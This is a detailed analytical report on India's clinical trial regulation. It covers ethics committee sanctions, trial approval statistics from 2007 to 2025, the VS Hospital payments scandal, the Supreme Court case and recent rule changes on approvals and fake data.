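The DCGI also barred two investigators from new trials, one for 24 months and the other for six. The suspended committee may not approve new trials, but it must keep monitoring current ones and send CDSCO monthly safety reports. Stopping treatment abruptly could harm cancer patients, so the trials had to continue under supervision, but the order leaves that supervision to a committee CDSCO had just found unfit. CDSCO could have assigned it to another registered committee in the city. South First interpreted the order as barring the hospital from new trials. However, the 2019 Rules let a hospital without a committee use one nearby, and it is unclear whether a hospital with a suspended committee may do the same.

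Whalesbook's *HealthCare Global Enterprises Unit's Ethics Committee Suspended for 24 Months*, a report for investors, said the company was considering its legal options and expected little financial effect. There appears to have been no appeal decision by December 2026.

Registration gave the DCGI a sanction he had lacked in the Axis case, and the requirement for an outside chair put someone on the committee who was willing to complain. But registration did not uncover the problems. Eli Lilly had ended the hospital's part in two trials in February 2023, citing serious breaches of good practice, more than two years before CDSCO's inspection. The inspection came after the chairman's warnings reached the press, and CDSCO then took over 11 months to suspend the committee.

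### Seven cancellations

In July, CDSCO (2026) announced that it had cancelled the registrations of seven other committees, in Kolkata, Delhi, Navi Mumbai, Ahmedabad and Pune, between July 2025 and May 2026. Roy (2026), in *CDSCO Cancels Registration of Seven Ethics Committees for Major Compliance Failures*, reports that CDSCO chose committees for inspection based on risk, considered their plans to correct the faults, and then asked them to show why it should not cancel their registrations. CDSCO carried out these inspections without a newspaper story to prompt them, which is an improvement on the HCG case.

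Five of the seven committees had registration numbers from 2013. Judging by the endings of those numbers, CDSCO renewed four of the registrations in 2019 and the fifth, for a committee in Pune, in 2024. It cancelled the Pune committee's registration in May 2026. Either these committees deteriorated after renewal, or the renewals missed faults that inspectors later found. Six of the seven also appear from their numbers to be independent committees. One had a registered address that included the name of a firm, Taab Biostudy Services, which should at least have prompted a question about its independence.

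CDSCO gave the same general reason for all seven, "serious deficiencies and major non-compliances", and did not describe what each had done. Business Standard's *CDSCO seeks views on single ethics review model for multicentre trials* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that several had failed to report serious adverse events correctly. Without the details, other committees cannot learn much from the cases, and participants in trials that the seven approved cannot tell whether anyone overlooked a danger to them.

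Even the basic facts are hard to look up. In August 2026, the newest list of registered committees on CDSCO's *Ethics Committee* page dated from December 2022, and the page still gave the length of registration as three years. Registration also doesn't help when a hospital bypasses proper ethical review. Medical Dialogues' *58 Unauthorised Clinical Trials Spark DCGI Ban on VS Hospital* reported that a hospital in Ahmedabad had done this.

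### One committee for many hospitals

In August 2026 CDSCO invited comments on a proposal to have one ethics committee review a trial for all the hospitals involved, which would make the quality of each committee matter more. It scheduled its consultation for 28 August. A trial at 20 hospitals now usually needs approval from 20 committees, which may ask for different changes to the same protocol. Under a 2026 addendum to the ICMR's guidelines, the hospitals would agree on one of them to coordinate the study, and its committee would do the review. The ICMR had already recommended lighter forms of cooperation in 2017 and 2023, but admitted that practical difficulties had kept most committees from using them.

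With fewer committees doing the main reviews, CDSCO could inspect each one more often, and members would see enough trials to become good at reviewing them. But a careless review would affect participants at all 20 hospitals. The coordinating committee might also know little about conditions at the other 19, as the registry's staff had warned about distant committees in 2011. And if sponsors can influence which hospital coordinates the study, they will have reason to prefer the one whose committee asks the fewest questions. CDSCO could limit that risk by allowing only accredited committees to review for other hospitals, which would give accreditation legal force where a bad review could do the most harm.

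## 2010 to 2026: Trial numbers before and after the reform

Clinical trial approvals in India fell from 2010 to their lowest point in 2013, and about three-fifths of the fall came before any of the new rules existed. Critics of the reform still usually blame it for driving trials out of the country. Barnes (2018), a health-care lawyer, used India as a case study in how regulatory uncertainty deters research, and Roy Chaudhury and Mehta linked the drop to the conditions the Supreme Court set in 2013.

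### Three ways of counting

The fullest series comes from the health ministry's answers to Parliament, which count every permission CDSCO granted for a trial of a new drug or vaccine, whether the trial ran only in India or in several countries. A Lok Sabha answer of November 2012 covers 2009 to 2011. *Approval of Applications for Clinical Trials* (Lok Sabha, 2015), *Clinical Trials of Medicines* (Lok Sabha, 2016) and a Lok Sabha answer of June 2019 continue the series. Roy reported the figures for 2021 to 2025 from an answer to the upper house.

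CDSCO's *Number of DCG(I) approved Clinical Trial registered in CTRI website* counts only approved trials listed in the national registry. Porter gives a CDSCO figure for 2013, and Mondaq's *Changes to the regulatory framework for clinical trials in India* gives totals for 2014 and 2015 that seem to belong to the same series. The numbers are much smaller in two news reports, PharmAsia News' *India Clinical-Trial Approvals Dropped to 23 Last Year From 270 In 2008* (2014) and The Hindu's *After a lull of five years, clinical trials on the rise* (2018), probably because they count only global trials.

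| Year | Applications | Permissions (ministry) | Approved trials (registry or CDSCO lists) | Probably global trials only | Sources, in column order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | – | 3 | – | CDSCO |
| 2008 | – | – | 65 | 270 | CDSCO; PharmAsia News |
| 2009 | 492 | 488 | 391 | – | Lok Sabha; CDSCO |
| 2010 | 546 | 529 | 500 | – | Lok Sabha; CDSCO |
| 2011 | 306 | 283 | 321 | – | Lok Sabha; CDSCO |
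| 2012 | 480 | 253 | 262 | – | Lok Sabha; CDSCO |
| 2013 | 207 | 73 | 107 | 23 or 17 | Lok Sabha; Porter; PharmAsia News, The Hindu |
| 2014 | 230 | 198 | 150 | – | Lok Sabha; Mondaq |
| 2015 | – | 216 | 81 | – | Lok Sabha; Mondaq |
| 2016 | – | 129 | – | – | Lok Sabha |
| 2017 | – | 213 | – | 97 | Lok Sabha; The Hindu |
| 2018 | – | 196 | – | – | Lok Sabha |
| 2019 (to 24 June) | – | 111 | – | – | Lok Sabha |
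| 2021 | – | 268 | – | – | Roy |
| 2022 | – | 219 | – | – | Roy |
| 2023 | – | 249 | – | – | Roy |
| 2024 | – | 213 | – | – | Roy |
| 2025 | – | 284 | – | – | Roy |

Sponsors did not have to register trials until 15 June 2009, so the registry figures for 2007 and 2008 are far too low. For 2008, PharmAsia News counts four times as many trials as the registry, even though its count is probably narrower. Barnes and Porter both present the early registry figures as the number of approvals. This makes the boom look like a rise from almost nothing to 500 in two or three years, but part of that rise was companies starting to register.

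On the ministry's count, CDSCO granted 213 permissions in 2017, 84% of the 253 in 2012. The Hindu concluded that numbers were still far below their old level, but it compared the ministry's 2012 figure with a different count, which had 17 approvals for 2013 and 97 for 2017.

The registry's total is also a poor guide to the number of drug trials, because it covers research of every kind. Borah, Samanta and colleagues downloaded all 52,149 records in April 2023 for *In India, most principal investigators have run very few trials* (2024). Only 7,516 (14%) were trials of drugs, vaccines or similar treatments that recruited in India and were not postgraduate theses.

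### The fall before the rules

In 2011 companies sent CDSCO 306 applications, 44% fewer than the year before. CDSCO still granted nearly as many permissions as it received applications, so the fall in trials that year began with companies applying for fewer. The number of people in registered trials also fell, from 116,033 to 70,352.

Sariola and colleagues attribute this first drop to public criticism and the economic recession. The criticism fits the dates, since the press reported the deaths in the HPV vaccine project in early 2010 and the Bhopal and Indore stories followed. The recession fits less well. The world economy was at its worst in 2008 and 2009, but CDSCO granted 488 permissions in 2009 and more in 2010. Companies plan trials well ahead, though, so the recession may have had a delayed effect.

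Applications recovered to 480 in 2012, close to the 2009 figure, even though Swasthya Adhikar Manch had gone to the Supreme Court that February and MPs had accused CDSCO of collusion in May. Yet permissions fell again, to 253. This time the change was at CDSCO, which granted little more than half as many permissions as it received applications, compared with almost as many in 2009 and 2010. The new specialist advisory committees date from March 2011, according to Parliament of India records, and Mondaq reports that they made approval much slower. Delay is the most likely explanation for the fall, though the totals do not separate pending applications from those that CDSCO refused or companies withdrew.

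Slower approval was not necessarily a loss. The office had nine senior officers to read 546 applications and granted 529 permissions, so it cannot have been screening very strictly.

The number of trials fell from 500 in 2010 to 262 in 2012, before the first of the new rules came on 30 January 2013. BioSpectrum's *Clinical trial numbers in India drop drastically* (2013) appeared four weeks after that date, but its headline refers to this earlier drop.

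### What 2013 added

The second fall was steeper, with applications dropping by 57% and permissions by 71% in 2013. Sariola and colleagues describe the 2013 level as about half that of 2011 and 2012, which understates the fall. The ministry's figure of 73 permissions was about a quarter of the average for those two years, and even the higher figure of 107 was little more than a third.

Health minister Azad told Parliament that applications had fallen because regulation was stringent (Koul, 2014, *Despite drop in clinical trials, strengthened regulations top priority*). In another answer covering the same three years, the government reported "no definite pattern" in the volume of trials, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 253 permissions to 73.

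Three changes came within three weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. The DCGI announced a pause on new approvals from 22 January, the compensation rule took effect on 30 January, and on 6 February the ministry put two more committees above the existing ones. The pause and the committees held up permissions directly, so the fall in applications is better evidence that sponsors were deterred. However, a company might also hold back an application if it knew that approvals had stopped.

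Some popular explanations for the fall in trial permissions cite measures that came too late to have caused it. The Supreme Court set its three tests in October 2013. In July 2014, when permissions were already recovering, CDSCO limited each investigator to three trials. The limit may also have affected fewer people than its critics thought. Borah and colleagues found that only 251 of 3,916 lead investigators (6.4%) had run more than three trials in all the years the registry covered. However, they counted only the person in overall charge of each trial, so they would have missed a doctor who ran one hospital's part of many trials led by other people.

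Sponsors complained most about the wording on compensation. Suneela Thatte of the Indian Society for Clinical Research, a professional association, told The Hindu that the open-ended promise of free medical care could tempt people to enrol. Pathan, Bhende and colleagues (2024) argue in *Across Time* that the reform was an "over-correction" and that sponsors held back while they waited for officials to clarify the rules. The paper is an editorial by staff at a heart centre in Gujarat. It presents no new data and relies on one earlier policy paper for its account of the period, so it counts as informed opinion.

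The figures for 2014 partly support them. Permissions almost tripled, to 198, before the ministry corrected the compensation rule in December. But the ministry's total includes permissions for applications from earlier years, so much of the increase probably came from CDSCO working through its backlog. New applications rose only from 207 to 230. Sponsors were evidently still wary a year after the pause, while the badly drafted rule was still in force. The later figures are harder to fit, because permissions rose slightly in 2015 and then fell to 129 in 2016, after the ministry had corrected the compensation rule and narrowed the one on video consent.

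A rough calculation helps to separate foreign sponsors' decisions from conditions inside India. The DCGI approved 157 global trials in the 14 months to the end of 2012, or about 135 a year, which leaves about 118 other permissions in 2012. If PharmAsia News' 23 approvals for 2013 were all the global trials, there were 50 others that year. Global trials would then have fallen by 83% and the rest by 58%. We would expect a steep fall in global trials, since the court case was mainly about foreign companies' new drugs. The fall in the other trials is more useful for identifying causes. Trials that ran only in India were less likely to be part of a multinational's plans, so their decline points to the regulator and the rules.

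### The sponsors who left

Porter reports that in 2013 the US National Institutes of Health suspended around 40 trials planned in India. Indian and foreign drug companies reportedly moved research to China, Thailand and Malaysia. Analysts estimated that the Indian trial industry lost $150 million to $200 million that year. That would be 30% to 40% of Frost and Sullivan's estimate of the market in 2010-11, though the industry's estimates of its own size tended to be high.

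Sariola and colleagues add that AstraZeneca and the CRO Quintiles closed units in Bangalore and Hyderabad. These closures are weak evidence of the rules' effect, because large companies shut research units for many reasons. The NIH's decision is stronger evidence. As a public funder, the NIH has no drug to sell and no shareholders who want cheap trials, so it had less reason than a company to avoid India merely because protecting participants had become more expensive.

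### A heart trial caught in the middle

The best evidence of the rules' effects inside hospitals comes from a trial that was already recruiting when they were introduced. *The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)* (Joseph, Pais and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of whether a single pill combining three blood-pressure drugs with a cholesterol-lowering statin could prevent heart attacks and strokes in people who had not yet had one. The researchers planned to enrol 5,000 people in two years, but took five years to enrol 5,713, of whom 2,739 were in India.

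Of the 22 Indian sites recruiting in 2013, five closed partly because of the new requirements. Investigators at the others often told the researchers that the rules had raised their costs and complicated recruitment. The Indian sites enrolled 375 people in the first half of 2013, their highest six-month total up to then, and 106 in the first half of 2015, a fall of 72%. If all the sites had recruited equally, losing five would have cut enrolment by only about 23%, and most of the decline would have come from sites that stayed open.

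Enrolment also fell in those years in the Philippines, the second-largest recruiter, but never by more than 32% in six months, and it recovered sooner. If the Indian sites had lost only 32%, they would have enrolled about 255 people in the first half of 2015. By this comparison, a little over half of the Indian decline was specific to India.

That estimate is crude because it starts from India's best half-year, which exaggerates any fall, and relies on a single comparison country. Joseph and colleagues, who ran the trial, were frustrated by the delays but acknowledge that modest funding and changes in the number of sites also affected recruitment. They cite an analysis in which registered phase II and III trials in India fell by more than 70% between 2013 and 2016, but the ministry's permissions rose from 73 to 129 over the same period.

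India approved their trial within three to six months, about as fast as the Philippines and Malaysia. The researchers gave up on China, Brazil and Argentina after two years of trying. So sponsors may not simply have gone somewhere easier.

### Was the loss a gain?

Many activists thought India was better off without some of these trials. They believed companies had come because the rules were lax and patients had no other way of getting treatment. On this view, India should not have wanted any trial whose sponsor would leave over having to compensate the injured and explain the trial on camera. Sariola and colleagues argue that the fall in trial numbers after the rules tightened confirms this. But numbers would also have fallen if good sponsors had found the rules confusing or the approvals slow, so the fall alone doesn't show that the activists were right.

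A better argument for the activists' view is that many trials did little for Indian patients, whose doctors often could not prescribe the drug afterwards. Without such trials, patients lose little beyond the care they would have received while enrolled.

The official record does not show how many of the lost trials were unsafe. The ministry told the Lok Sabha in November 2012 that CDSCO had investigated nine cases of alleged irregularities since 2009 and carried out 14 routine inspections, three of which had so far led to warning letters. Over the same period, CDSCO had granted more than 1,500 permissions.

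Some of the trials India lost or delayed were clearly useful to the country. TIPS-3 tested cheap, familiar drugs against heart disease, a common cause of death in India, and Médecins Sans Frontières wanted to study HIV patients with tuberculosis. A multinational with a valuable new cancer drug can pay for lawyers, insurance and cameras more easily than a charity or university. The rules may therefore have most hindered the research that activists would have wanted to keep.

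The decline in trials also harmed other patients. CDSCO normally requires a phase III trial in India before a company can sell a new drug there. Shankar and Phadke (2026), in *India's clinical trials landscape*, write that because of the decline, several life-saving drugs reached India years after they reached other countries. They are lawyers at a commercial firm and do not name the drugs, but it is plausible that fewer trials led to later approvals.

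Deaths during trials eventually fell, from 590 in 2013 to 443 in 2014 and 162 in 2015, according to ministry figures reported in The Hindu. More patients died in 2013 than in 2012, even though approvals had collapsed, because most of those who died will have joined trials that CDSCO approved earlier. Without the number of participants in each year, these totals cannot show whether trials became safer or there were just fewer of them. Officials attributed about 8% of the 2013 deaths (46) to the trials, compared with 4% in 2012, possibly because the new procedure for examining deaths caught cases the old one had missed.

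### How far the numbers have recovered

CDSCO granted 284 permissions in 2025, one more than in 2011 and just over half of the 2010 peak. The average for 2021 to 2025 was about 247 a year, almost exactly the 2012 level. The totals go up and down from year to year without a clear trend. The figures in the June 2019 answer end on 24 June and the next ones begin in 2021, so the series has a gap of about 18 months that includes the start of the pandemic.

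Trial numbers have recovered compared with 2012, when the advisory committees were already at work, but not compared with the 2010 peak. That peak is not a sensible target, because CDSCO approved almost everything in 2010 and the MPs' report later showed how poorly it had examined some drugs.

Trial permissions have risen with most of the protections still in place. Porter expected sponsors to accept a modest rise in cost for well-run trials, because a scandal damages their reputation and foreign regulators can reject unethical data. He thought India would find it very hard to impose more expensive obligations, such as free medicine after a trial ends, without losing business. The 2019 Rules then imposed a limited version of that obligation, and permissions rose from an average of 205 a year in 2017 and 2018 to 247 a year between 2021 and 2025. Poonam Bagai, who chairs the children's cancer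 charity CanKids, credits the rules on compensation, recorded consent and ethics committees with improving safeguards, according to Newslaundry's *India wants 1,000 new clinical trial sites* (2026). The evidence fits the view that confusion and delay reduced trial numbers more than the protections did.

Claims about India's global standing are less certain. Shankar and Phadke repeat a report that the Indian trial industry grew by 80% a year between 2019 and 2024 and made India the third-largest destination for trials. Growth at that rate would multiply the industry almost 19 times in five years, but permissions rose only from 196 in 2018 to 213 in 2024. The ranking may rest on registry entries, and most of the roughly 18,000 records added to India's registry in the 14 months to July 2024 were probably not drug trials, judging by the sample that Borah and colleagues sorted.

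Third place would presumably put India behind the United States and China, but the size of the gap depends on which trials are counted. Registries elsewhere include trials of surgery and behavioural therapy, which Indian law does not treat as clinical trials, so comparing their totals with CDSCO's 284 permissions would exaggerate the gap. Using India's own registry instead would add thousands of student theses. A fair comparison would count drug trials of the same phases, in the same year, in all three countries.

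Nobody knows how many trials India would have hosted without the reform, because the rules took effect across the whole country at once and left no group of Indian hospitals under the old system to compare against. A permission for a trial of 30 people also counts the same as one for 3,000. Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing India's numbers from 2008 onwards with those of Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines, which competed for some of the same trials. They could also ask companies why they withdrew 25 approved global trials before enrolling anyone.

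## 2019 to 2026: How far the trial rules are enforced

CDSCO now grants about as many trial permissions a year as it did in 2012, but under stricter rules. How well those rules protect participants depends on what the regulator does after granting permission, and officials have published little about that.

### Inspections and staff

Trial inspections peaked in 2013, as far as published figures show. The ministry had told Parliament of only 14 routine inspections between 2009 and November 2012. By 30 September 2013 the government could report to the Supreme Court that inspectors had visited 577 trial sites and that CDSCO had asked for explanations in 235 cases. If officials counted the same way both times, nearly all of those visits took place within about ten months. The judges were pressing the ministry for facts that year, and CDSCO had almost stopped approving global trials, which probably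 left its officers more time for inspections. A request for an explanation only starts a case, so the 235 is not a count of penalties.

Recent answers to Parliament give much less information. An MP asked whether drug companies that had bought electoral bonds, a since-abolished way of giving money to political parties, had also run unethical trials. The Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers replied that the regulator can demand an explanation, send a warning letter, let a trial continue after corrections, refuse to accept the data, or bar the company for a time, but it named no company and gave no figures.

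The government counts its inspections of drug factories. The Week's *905 drug-manufacturing units inspected since 2022 action taken against 694* (2025) reports that the health minister told the upper house officials had acted against more than three-quarters of the firms they inspected. The officials chose the firms by risk, so we can infer little from this share about the average factory, and nothing about hospitals. A similar total for trial sites would be easy to compile, but no recent one seems to be public.

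| Period | Who was inspected or penalised | What officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to November 2012 | Trials | 14 routine inspections, 3 of them leading to warning letters |
| Up to September 2013 | Trial sites | 577 visits, 235 requests for explanation |
| 2022 to July 2025 | Drug factories | 905 inspections, action against 694 firms |
| July 2025 to May 2026 | Ethics committees | 7 registrations cancelled |
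| June 2026 | HCG hospital, Bengaluru | 1 committee suspended, 2 investigators barred |

Permanent staff filled 124 of CDSCO's 327 posts in October 2011, but a matching count for 2026 is hard to find. Amulya Nidhi of Swasthya Adhikar Manch, the group that brought the Supreme Court case, told Newslaundry that the DCGI appears to be short of regulators, but he was inferring this from trials that went unmonitored. The finance minister promised in the 2026-27 budget to strengthen CDSCO. According to *India is the Pharmacy of the World* (Sankaran and Manur, 2026), the aim is to match other countries' approval times. That requires staff to read applications, which is different work from visiting hospitals to monitor trials.

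### The VS Hospital trials

In 2025 it emerged that doctors at a public hospital in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, had run dozens of trials for private payment over four years. The hospital, Sheth VS General, belongs to the city government, the Ahmedabad Municipal Corporation. In January 2019 the city opened a new hospital, SVP, on the same premises and kept VS open with 500 beds. A city official told Medical Dialogues that VS lost the use of SVP's ethics committee in 2021, which should have ended trials there. That year Devang Rana, who taught pharmacology at the city's medical college, became head of clinical trials at VS.

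Doctors at VS signed 65 trial agreements, but seven of the trials were cancelled or never began. The other 58, the number given in headlines, involved more than 500 patients. When the city investigated, 48 had finished and ten were still running. In The Week's *15 doctors siphoned off Rs 1.87 cr from clinical trials* (2025), an official on the city's inquiry panel said the doctors rewrote the clauses that divided the money, then asked site management organisations, firms that act between hospitals and drug companies, to pay them directly. Fifteen doctors received 1.87 crore rupees (about $200,000) in their own accounts, and Newslaundry reports that the hospital's medical superintendent was one of them.

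That is about 37,000 rupees for each patient. The petitioners in the Supreme Court case alleged that participants received 200 to 500 rupees each, according to Counterview's *Supreme Court seeks Centre's response on unethical clinical trials in Gujarat* (2025). Some of the doctors' money presumably paid for running the trials, as Pandya had argued about Indore, but the hospital had no accounts that would show how much.

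Rajshree Kesari, a councillor from the opposition Congress party, brought the matter to light, and the city opened its inquiry on 19 April 2025. Swasthya Adhikar Manch described the trials to the Supreme Court in an affidavit dated 23 April. The DCGI's regional officers first inspected VS on 5 May. Vibes of India's *DCGI Finally Acts on 58 Suspected Illegal Trials At VS Hospital* (2025) cites a city official who said these officers could not recall a single routine inspection of the VS trial site in four years, although they had regularly inspected SVP next door. Unlike VS, SVP had its own ethics committee. The official's remark is second-hand, and the city had an interest in sharing the blame.

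A trial in a city hospital needs several kinds of permission. The trials that the press called illegal or unauthorised clearly lacked the city's consent. Their ethics approval is disputed. Most accounts describe a private committee outside the hospital, which the 2019 Rules allow if the committee is registered and close enough to the hospital. Parul Shah, the hospital's superintendent in 2025, said that Rana and her predecessor, Manish Patel, had instead put together a committee of doctors themselves, which would be a much more serious breach. Nobody has shown that the DCGI's permission was lacking, and drug companies would have had little use for data from trials he had not approved.

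Shah also said that the hospital stopped all trials in December 2024, after its management learnt of the irregularities, although Patel, the superintendent, had been party to them. But the panel counted ten trials still under way when it began work in April. Either way, if the management knew in December, it had four months to tell the DCGI.

What happened to the patients is less clear than what happened to the money. A member of the city's team told Newslaundry that the team had studied the agreements for 62 trials and found everything concerning patients in order. Another city official told Medical Dialogues that the doctors had not kept the trial documents. Both could be true, because an agreement can promise proper consent and insurance that nobody then provides. The city found no substance in Kesari's allegation that three patients had died because of the trials. But the city was investigating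 its own hospital, and when people raised concerns about conflicts of interest, it added its own health officer to the panel.

The DCGI told the city to run no more trials at VS. The city suspended Rana and ended the contracts of eight other doctors. The remaining six had already retired or left. Gujarat Samachar's *Congress councillor claims inaction, hush up in ₹18-cr clinical research scam* (2026) reports that the city had recovered 35 lakh rupees (about $37,000) from 14 doctors by February 2026. It also reports Kesari's complaint that nobody had gone to the police. No sponsor appears to have faced a penalty, though companies' money had gone into private accounts for four years.

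The headline figure of 18 crore rupees and the 17 to 20 crore in the petitioners' affidavit are about ten times what the panel found. Kesari told the city's council that two doctors still owed 93 lakh and 58 lakh. Adding the 35 lakh already recovered gives 1.86 crore, almost exactly the panel's total. The larger sum may be everything the companies paid, or it may be the result of a misplaced decimal point. The city seems to be trying to recover only the smaller amount.

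The member of the city's team blamed the rules, which in his view cover the clinical side of a trial but not its finances. He wanted a national policy that sets the investigator's and the hospital's shares. Fixed shares would suit some trials badly because costs vary a great deal. Requiring sponsors to pay only into an audited hospital account would be simpler and would have prevented this arrangement. Pandya had proposed separate audited accounts in 2012, and in August 2013 the DCGI had ordered sponsors to disclose what they paid investigators. If sponsors were still obeying that order in Ahmedabad, CDSCO already held figures that should have prompted a visit.

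### Deaths, compensation and consent

The petitioners' main evidence of weak enforcement is a count of 8,205 deaths and 37,711 serious adverse events between 2005 and July 2025. Counterview's *Staggering toll of clinical trials, 8,205 deaths* (2026) reports that Swasthya Adhikar Manch compiled the count from government records and replies to freedom of information requests.

The petitioners' totals fit the official data. Ministry figures for 2005 to 2015 alone add up to 3,839 deaths. The petitioners' earlier count, for 2005 to 2020, gave 34,390 deaths and serious adverse events. Of these, 6,500 were deaths, leaving 27,890 events that people survived. The new figure of 37,711 is higher by 9,821, exactly the number that the ministry gave Parliament for 2021 to 2025. Roy also gives that number as 8,821 in one place, but the match suggests this is a misprint. The petitioners' count is therefore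 probably a fair sum of what sponsors and investigators reported.

Like the official totals, the count of 8,205 includes deaths from any cause, although Counterview's phrase "toll of clinical trials" implies that the trials caused them all. Officials attributed about 3% of deaths to the trials from 2005 to 2012 and about 8% in 2013. Those shares would mean the trials caused about 250 to 650 of the 8,205 deaths. The true number could be higher, because the petitioners have good reason to distrust the official findings, particularly the early ones.

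The same problem weakens the petitioners' complaint that only a small fraction of victims or their families have received compensation. If most deaths were unrelated to the trials, a fair system would compensate only a small fraction. The useful measure is what share of families received payment when officials attributed a relative's death to a trial, and how long they waited. The HCG hospital did badly by that measure, since three payments were recommended and there was no evidence that anyone had made them.

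Newslaundry describes a more recent allegation from Hyderabad. In August 2025, a man promised 20,000 rupees to join a trial of heart failure drugs complained of severe chest pain, a few days after another participant with similar complaints had died. The company allegedly threatened him, gave him 500 rupees and sent him to a government hospital. If this is true, it broke its duty to provide free medical care while the cause of his pain was still in doubt.

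Nidhi also says that nobody is recording the consent of vulnerable participants on video. Since 2015 these recordings have been required only in trials of new chemical or molecular entities, so some of the omissions are lawful. Where recording is required, the rule ought to be among the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can ask to see the file.

Poor explanation of a trial is harder to detect. Ritu Bhalla, who had survived blood cancer twice, told Newslaundry that a woman in a Delhi hospital asked her to give a blood sample and sign a consent sheet for a trial. The woman was annoyed when Bhalla asked for the information sheet, and nobody explained the study. Bhalla refused. The records would show proper consent from a patient who signed in the same situation and would omit one who refused.

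### The Supreme Court case, fourteen years on

The government wants to end the case that started the reform. In January 2025 its lawyer, Archana Pathak Dave, told the Supreme Court that the petition had become "infructuous", meaning it no longer served a purpose, because the ministry had issued the 2019 Rules and amended them in 2024. The Hitavada's *Trials of medicines often done in poor countries* (2025) reports that the judges gave the petitioners' lawyer, Sanjay Parikh, four weeks to file objections. That spring, the court told the government to respond to the affidavit about VS Hospital.

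At a hearing on 21 April 2026, Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe asked the petitioners for a single set of documents listing the steps taken so far and the remaining shortcomings. ThePrint's *SC seeks composite documents on clinical trial rules and shortcomings in those* (2026) reports that Parikh said he was not challenging the rules themselves, but argued that they had gaps, including the lack of a proper procedure for enrolling participants. The Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Seeks Report On Gaps In Drug Trial Rules* also reports Nidhi's claim that 22 people had died in Bhopal and 33 in Indore after trials, again without distinguishing the causes of death. The judges set the next hearing for 27 April. As of December 2026, the press appears not to have reported that hearing or any later order.

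The government's argument is strong if the case was meant to obtain better rules, because India has them and Parikh accepts them. But Swasthya Adhikar Manch had also asked for an investigation of about 400 trials from 2007 to 2012, and the 2019 rules do not provide one.

In January 2013 the government promised the court that the health secretary would supervise trials of new chemical entities, and the ministry set up the Apex Committee for this purpose. Nidhi told Newslaundry that no such committee has met and that trials now get approval without it. The committee was making recommendations in March 2013, so his claim cannot be true of the whole period, but it may be true of recent years. If it is, the ministry has treated its own rules as releasing it from its promise.

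On the other hand, a court is a slow way to supervise hospitals. The judges learnt about VS only because the petitioners told them, and they were still collecting documents almost a year after asking the government to respond. They could close the case on condition that CDSCO publish its inspections, penalties and compensation orders every year. That would give the public most of what the petitioners have had to obtain through information requests, without a judge having to keep asking for it.

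### Penalties for fake data

In August 2026 the health ministry announced that it could bar companies that submit fake or fabricated data from applying again. Until then, the authorities could reject the application or cancel an existing licence. *Centre debars drug firms filing fake data for regulatory approval* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026) reports that the authority must first ask the applicant for an explanation, and that the applicant can appeal.

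Bajeli-Datt identifies the new rule as G.S.R. 756(E), dated 16 October 2025, but that is the number of the draft. The details here come from the draft, which Roy (2025) reproduced in full in *Health Ministry Drafts Rule to Debar Pharma Applicants*, and may have changed since. The draft covered misleading information as well as fabrication. It also covered papers that someone else submitted on the applicant's behalf, so an applicant could not avoid exclusion by blaming a consultant. The authority could exclude an applicant for as long as it thought fit. Six of the seven new clauses gave a right of appeal within 30 days, but rule 122DBA did not, probably by oversight.

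The rule has less effect on trials than the announcement might suggest. It amends the Drugs Rules of 1945, which govern matters such as licences to make and sell medicines, while trials have had their own rules since 2019. The 2019 rules already let the DCGI reject a sponsor's results and bar the sponsor from future trials. A company caught inventing trial data might now also lose the chance to apply for a manufacturing licence. But officials still have to detect the fraud, and they seldom can from an application alone. At HCG, inspectors found the conflicting minutes only because they went to the hospital.

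Criminal penalties have played little visible part in the trials system, and the 2013 bill that would have added them never became law. Since April 2025, companies have been able to pay a sum to receive immunity from prosecution for some other offences under the drugs law. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Synapse* (2026) explains that officials may refuse a company's request for immunity, or withdraw the immunity if the company concealed something important. Such settlements save years in court, but a large company may come to treat the payment as a cost of business.

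### Faster approvals and 1,000 new sites

While the Supreme Court was asking about gaps in enforcement, the government was making trials easier to start. An amendment of 20 January 2026 lets companies make or obtain most new drugs for laboratory and animal testing once CDSCO has acknowledged an online notice, without waiting for permission. Some hazardous groups, such as sex hormones and drugs that kill cells, still need permission. Where companies need permission to make a drug for testing, the amendment cuts the time limit for a decision from 90 to 45 working days. Neither change puts anyone at direct risk, and both free officers for other work.

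A second amendment, issued a day later, does affect people, because it covers certain bioequivalence studies, which compare copies of drugs with the originals in healthy adults. A company may now begin such a study by notifying the regulator, without needing its permission, if the drug is taken by mouth, is meant only for export and is already approved in India or in one of several countries with established regulators. The study needs at least 18 volunteers and an ethics committee's approval. The amendment excludes drugs for which a small dosing error is dangerous.

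These bioequivalence studies are among the least risky studies on humans, because doctors already know the drug's effects. But now that CDSCO has given up its own review of them, the ethics committee is the only outside body that examines the plan before volunteers take the drug. Independent committees review many bioequivalence studies, and six of the seven committees whose registrations CDSCO cancelled in 2025 and 2026 appear to have been independent. CDSCO should therefore inspect independent committees more often.

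Sankaran and Manur want to go much further. They write that India has fewer than 40 first-in-human trials of new medicines a year, against more than 800 in the United States and more than 1,000 in China. They blame the Subject Expert Committees, which they say take at least six months, and sometimes years, to approve an application. The limit for drugs developed in India is 30 working days, but the delays probably persist because a regulator that asks a question in time prevents automatic approval and can then take as long as it likes. If so, the deadline does not protect small companies as the ministry intended.

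The article proposes letting any hospital, university or research institute set up its own expert committee, register it with CDSCO and approve phase I and phase II trials. Companies could apply to any committee they liked, and CDSCO would only be notified. The article notes that Australia has used such a system for 30 years, with safety results no worse than those in the United States. It is right that many committees could give each application more time than one overworked panel. But Sankaran founded a vaccine company that would benefit, and the article compares the proposed registration with the system for ethics committees, which checked documents and missed serious failures for years. Letting companies choose their own judges would also bring back a practice that MPs condemned in 2012, in which companies collected the expert letters supporting their applications.

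The largest change is the government's plan for 1,000 new accredited trial sites. The plan is part of Biopharma Shakti, a programme for the biotechnology drug industry. The 2026-27 budget set aside 10,000 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion) for the programme over five years. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta had put the existing number of trial centres at about a thousand, so the plan could roughly double the number of sites CDSCO has to monitor. Even at the 2013 pace of 577 visits in about ten months, inspectors would need almost three years to visit 2,000 sites once.

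If accreditation under the plan requires outside assessors to examine each site's work before its first trial, it would have the force that the Roy Chaudhury committee wanted and the government never provided. If it requires only another check of documents, the new sites will start with the same weakness as the old ones. Sachin Punatar, member secretary of an ethics committee at Tata Memorial Centre, a leading cancer institution, told Newslaundry that officials should monitor new sites and committees closely until they have enough experience.

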